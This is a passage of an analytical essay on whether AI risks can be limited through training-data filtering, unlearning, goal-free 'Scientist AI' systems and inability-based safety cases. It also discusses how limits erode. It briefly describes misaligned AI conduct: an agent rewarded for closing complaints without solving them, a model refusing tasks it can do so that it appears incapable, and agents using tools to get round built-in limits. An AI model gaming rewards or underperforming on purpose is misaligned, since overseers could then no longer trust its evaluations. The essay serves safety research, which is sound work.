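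Classifiers also make mistakes, a problem that *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses. The paper cites a biology classifier that finds 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. If a collection contained 10,000 dangerous documents, filtering with this classifier would miss 200 of them and remove about 12,500 harmless ones. The paper's method instead reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject. Documents that the classifier recognizes can change only that part, which the developer deletes after training. Dangerous documents that it misses also tend to change mainly the reserved part. The method slowed learning of everything else by 6%.

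*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removes medical texts from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, adds one step that lowers the probability the model assigns to those texts. Both studies measured how much retraining a model needed before it predicted text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Study | Model and subject | After filtering | After unlearning | With the study's own method |
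|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | 13 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million, on top of filtering | 2.09 million |

The resistance in the second row is surprisingly low. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a short novel, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The gap is probably partly because O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles. A model can pick up the style and vocabulary of such articles before it learns many facts. In these studies, filtering was harder to undo than unlearning alone, but the number of tokens needed to undo it depends heavily on the test.

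Anthropic found a modest effect when it filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, which was only 8.7 percentage points to begin with.

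OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, so outsiders can't judge how well their filters perform.

### When the knowledge comes back

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data limits the model only until someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers on the removed subject, and the filtered models did well when given the summary of the relevant paper with each question. Adding the scrambling method made the models worse at using the summaries, but no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on the subject and gave it the summaries.

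O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for dangerous text could read it without the model's help. This is somewhat reassuring about people misusing a chatbot, but less so about an agent acting alone, because the agent can run the search and use what it finds.

A model may also infer facts that the filter removed. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, without seeing any of the distances in its context window or writing out its reasoning. This is a real example of the basement problem. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts, so filtering can still help. But a developer can't be sure what a model knows just by checking what its training texts state.

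Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing unwanted goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. For example, an agent that learns to close complaints without solving them gets this aim from its reward rather than from documents, so filtering them would not prevent it. Filtering might help more with aims that a model copies from stories. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, along with texts that encourage such behavior, but they did not test this.

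### Knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, proposes a different kind of limit. His "Scientist AI", described with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), could learn as much as possible about the world but would not try to achieve anything in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. If two theories explained the data equally well, the system should report both instead of confidently choosing one.

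Bengio's proposed Scientist AI could extend its knowledge but is meant not to form its own goals. It could help researchers, including those working on AI safety. It could also estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, so that another program can block the action if the probability is too high.

The main weakness is that knowledge about actions can be used to carry them out. Someone could write a short program that queries the system for the command most likely to get into a company's network, runs it, feeds back the result and repeats. Together, the program and the system would be an agent, even though the system itself has no goals. Bengio's limit would therefore have to cover both the system and what people build around it. The limit also depends on training that produces honest probabilities rather than answers chosen for their effect on the reader, and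 nobody has shown that training can do this for a highly capable system.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a similar system, one that models the world but has no concept of itself. Its author thought that such a system could invent new technology and even improve itself safely. Like the behaviorist genie, it would have to avoid one subject, but a system that learns from the internet will read a lot about AI systems like itself.

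### Would a limited system stay limited?

The AI researcher David Krueger has discussed what he calls the convergent rationality thesis, the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational and more like agents as they grow more capable. If the thesis is right, an agent with a restricted hypothesis space, meaning one that can consider only certain kinds of explanation, will tend to expand that space where it proves inadequate, given enough computation and contact with the world. It might do so by using resources in its surroundings and eventually by modifying itself.

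For example, suppose a program that orders stock for a shop can represent demand only as a constant number per day, so it runs out of goods every December. If it can only place orders, it will keep making this mistake. But if it can also buy services, and training rewards it for avoiding empty shelves, it may learn to buy forecasts from a company that accounts for seasons. Its orders would then follow seasonal demand, even though the program itself still can't represent seasons.

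A critic summarizing the thesis wrote that AI systems "must" become rational in this way. Krueger thought that was too strong and said the idea was still too vague to agree or disagree with. He also argued that an AI could be dangerous without being very rational. For instance, it might plan only for the next million years and still outmanoeuvre people. The critic answered that a superintelligent system planning that far ahead would seem perfectly rational, and that a general warning about other dangerous traits would not change what anyone does until somebody identified a specific threat.

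The shop example suggests that the tendency is likely to matter when a system can take actions that make up for something it lacks. A chess program has no move that would give it a new concept, so its limits are stable. An agent that can write code, search the internet and store files has many ways to make up for a limit, and reinforcement learning rewards it for finding them. The message board at OpenAI shows that this can happen without any change to the weights, but one case does not show that agents generally overcome their limits.

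### Inability as a safety argument

Developers can also use a limit as evidence that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that developers could use in one for advanced AI. The simplest is inability, which means that the system could not cause a catastrophe. The other three are that outside controls would stop the system from causing one, that it would not cause one even if it could, and that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe.

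The inability argument now underlies much of the developers' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model stays below a threshold does not need the heavier safeguards. If tests are inconclusive, the developer may treat the model as capable. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons. There is the same uncertainty about the thresholds for AI research, and METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed one.

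To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to try hard to make it succeed. They need to give it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time, and fine-tune it on the task in case it has abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. If the model still fails after varied attempts, it probably lacks the ability. A refusal doesn't show this, because a model may refuse a task it can do.

Whether a model succeeds at a task also depends on how many times it tries. If a model fails a task 300 times, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. But a model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has a 22% chance of failing all 300, and someone who runs it 1,000 times will almost certainly see at least one success. Anyone who argues that a model can't do something therefore has to state how many attempts, copies and hours of computation the claim covers.

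Evidence that a model can't do something stops applying when its tools, memory or training change. Evidence that it doesn't know a subject no longer applies once it has a search engine. If it fails because it forgets what it has tried, a file for its notes may be enough. If its weights are public, anyone can retrain it. A successor also needs new tests. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to finish AISI's simulated company network, which was some evidence that it could not carry out a whole intrusion, but that evidence did not apply to Mythos Preview, which finished it.

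A good argument that a model can't do something covers a specific system, task and set of conditions, so someone can test it. The main problem with the general claim that language models are safe because they can't extend their knowledge is that it lacks these specifics, so people may keep repeating it after the systems have changed.

### The cost of ignorance

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, has explained why the company did not rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only very specific information had relatively little effect. Removing enough to be effective would probably have cut so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. He also expected filters to become less effective as models do more of their own research.

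One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that Wei had given too little detail for anyone to judge the result. In their own experiments, replacing the removed documents with general biology made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. The researcher suggested that a developer could train one filtered model for almost everyone, then teach a copy the missing subject and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. Another participant objected that the developer would still have to control what the filtered model does with information it looks up, and wouldn't need the filter if they could do that. The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor what users do with them.

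A developer can remove the small share of training data that covers weapons biology and keep a product that most customers would find just as useful. Removing the knowledge needed for self-improvement or intrusion, the outcomes that worry people most, would take away a large part of what customers and developers want from the model. To break into most systems, a model needs to know programming and how known flaws work, and it needs the same knowledge to fix those flaws. A model that knew no machine learning might be unable to improve its successor, but it would also be useless for the AI research that developers are trying to speed up.
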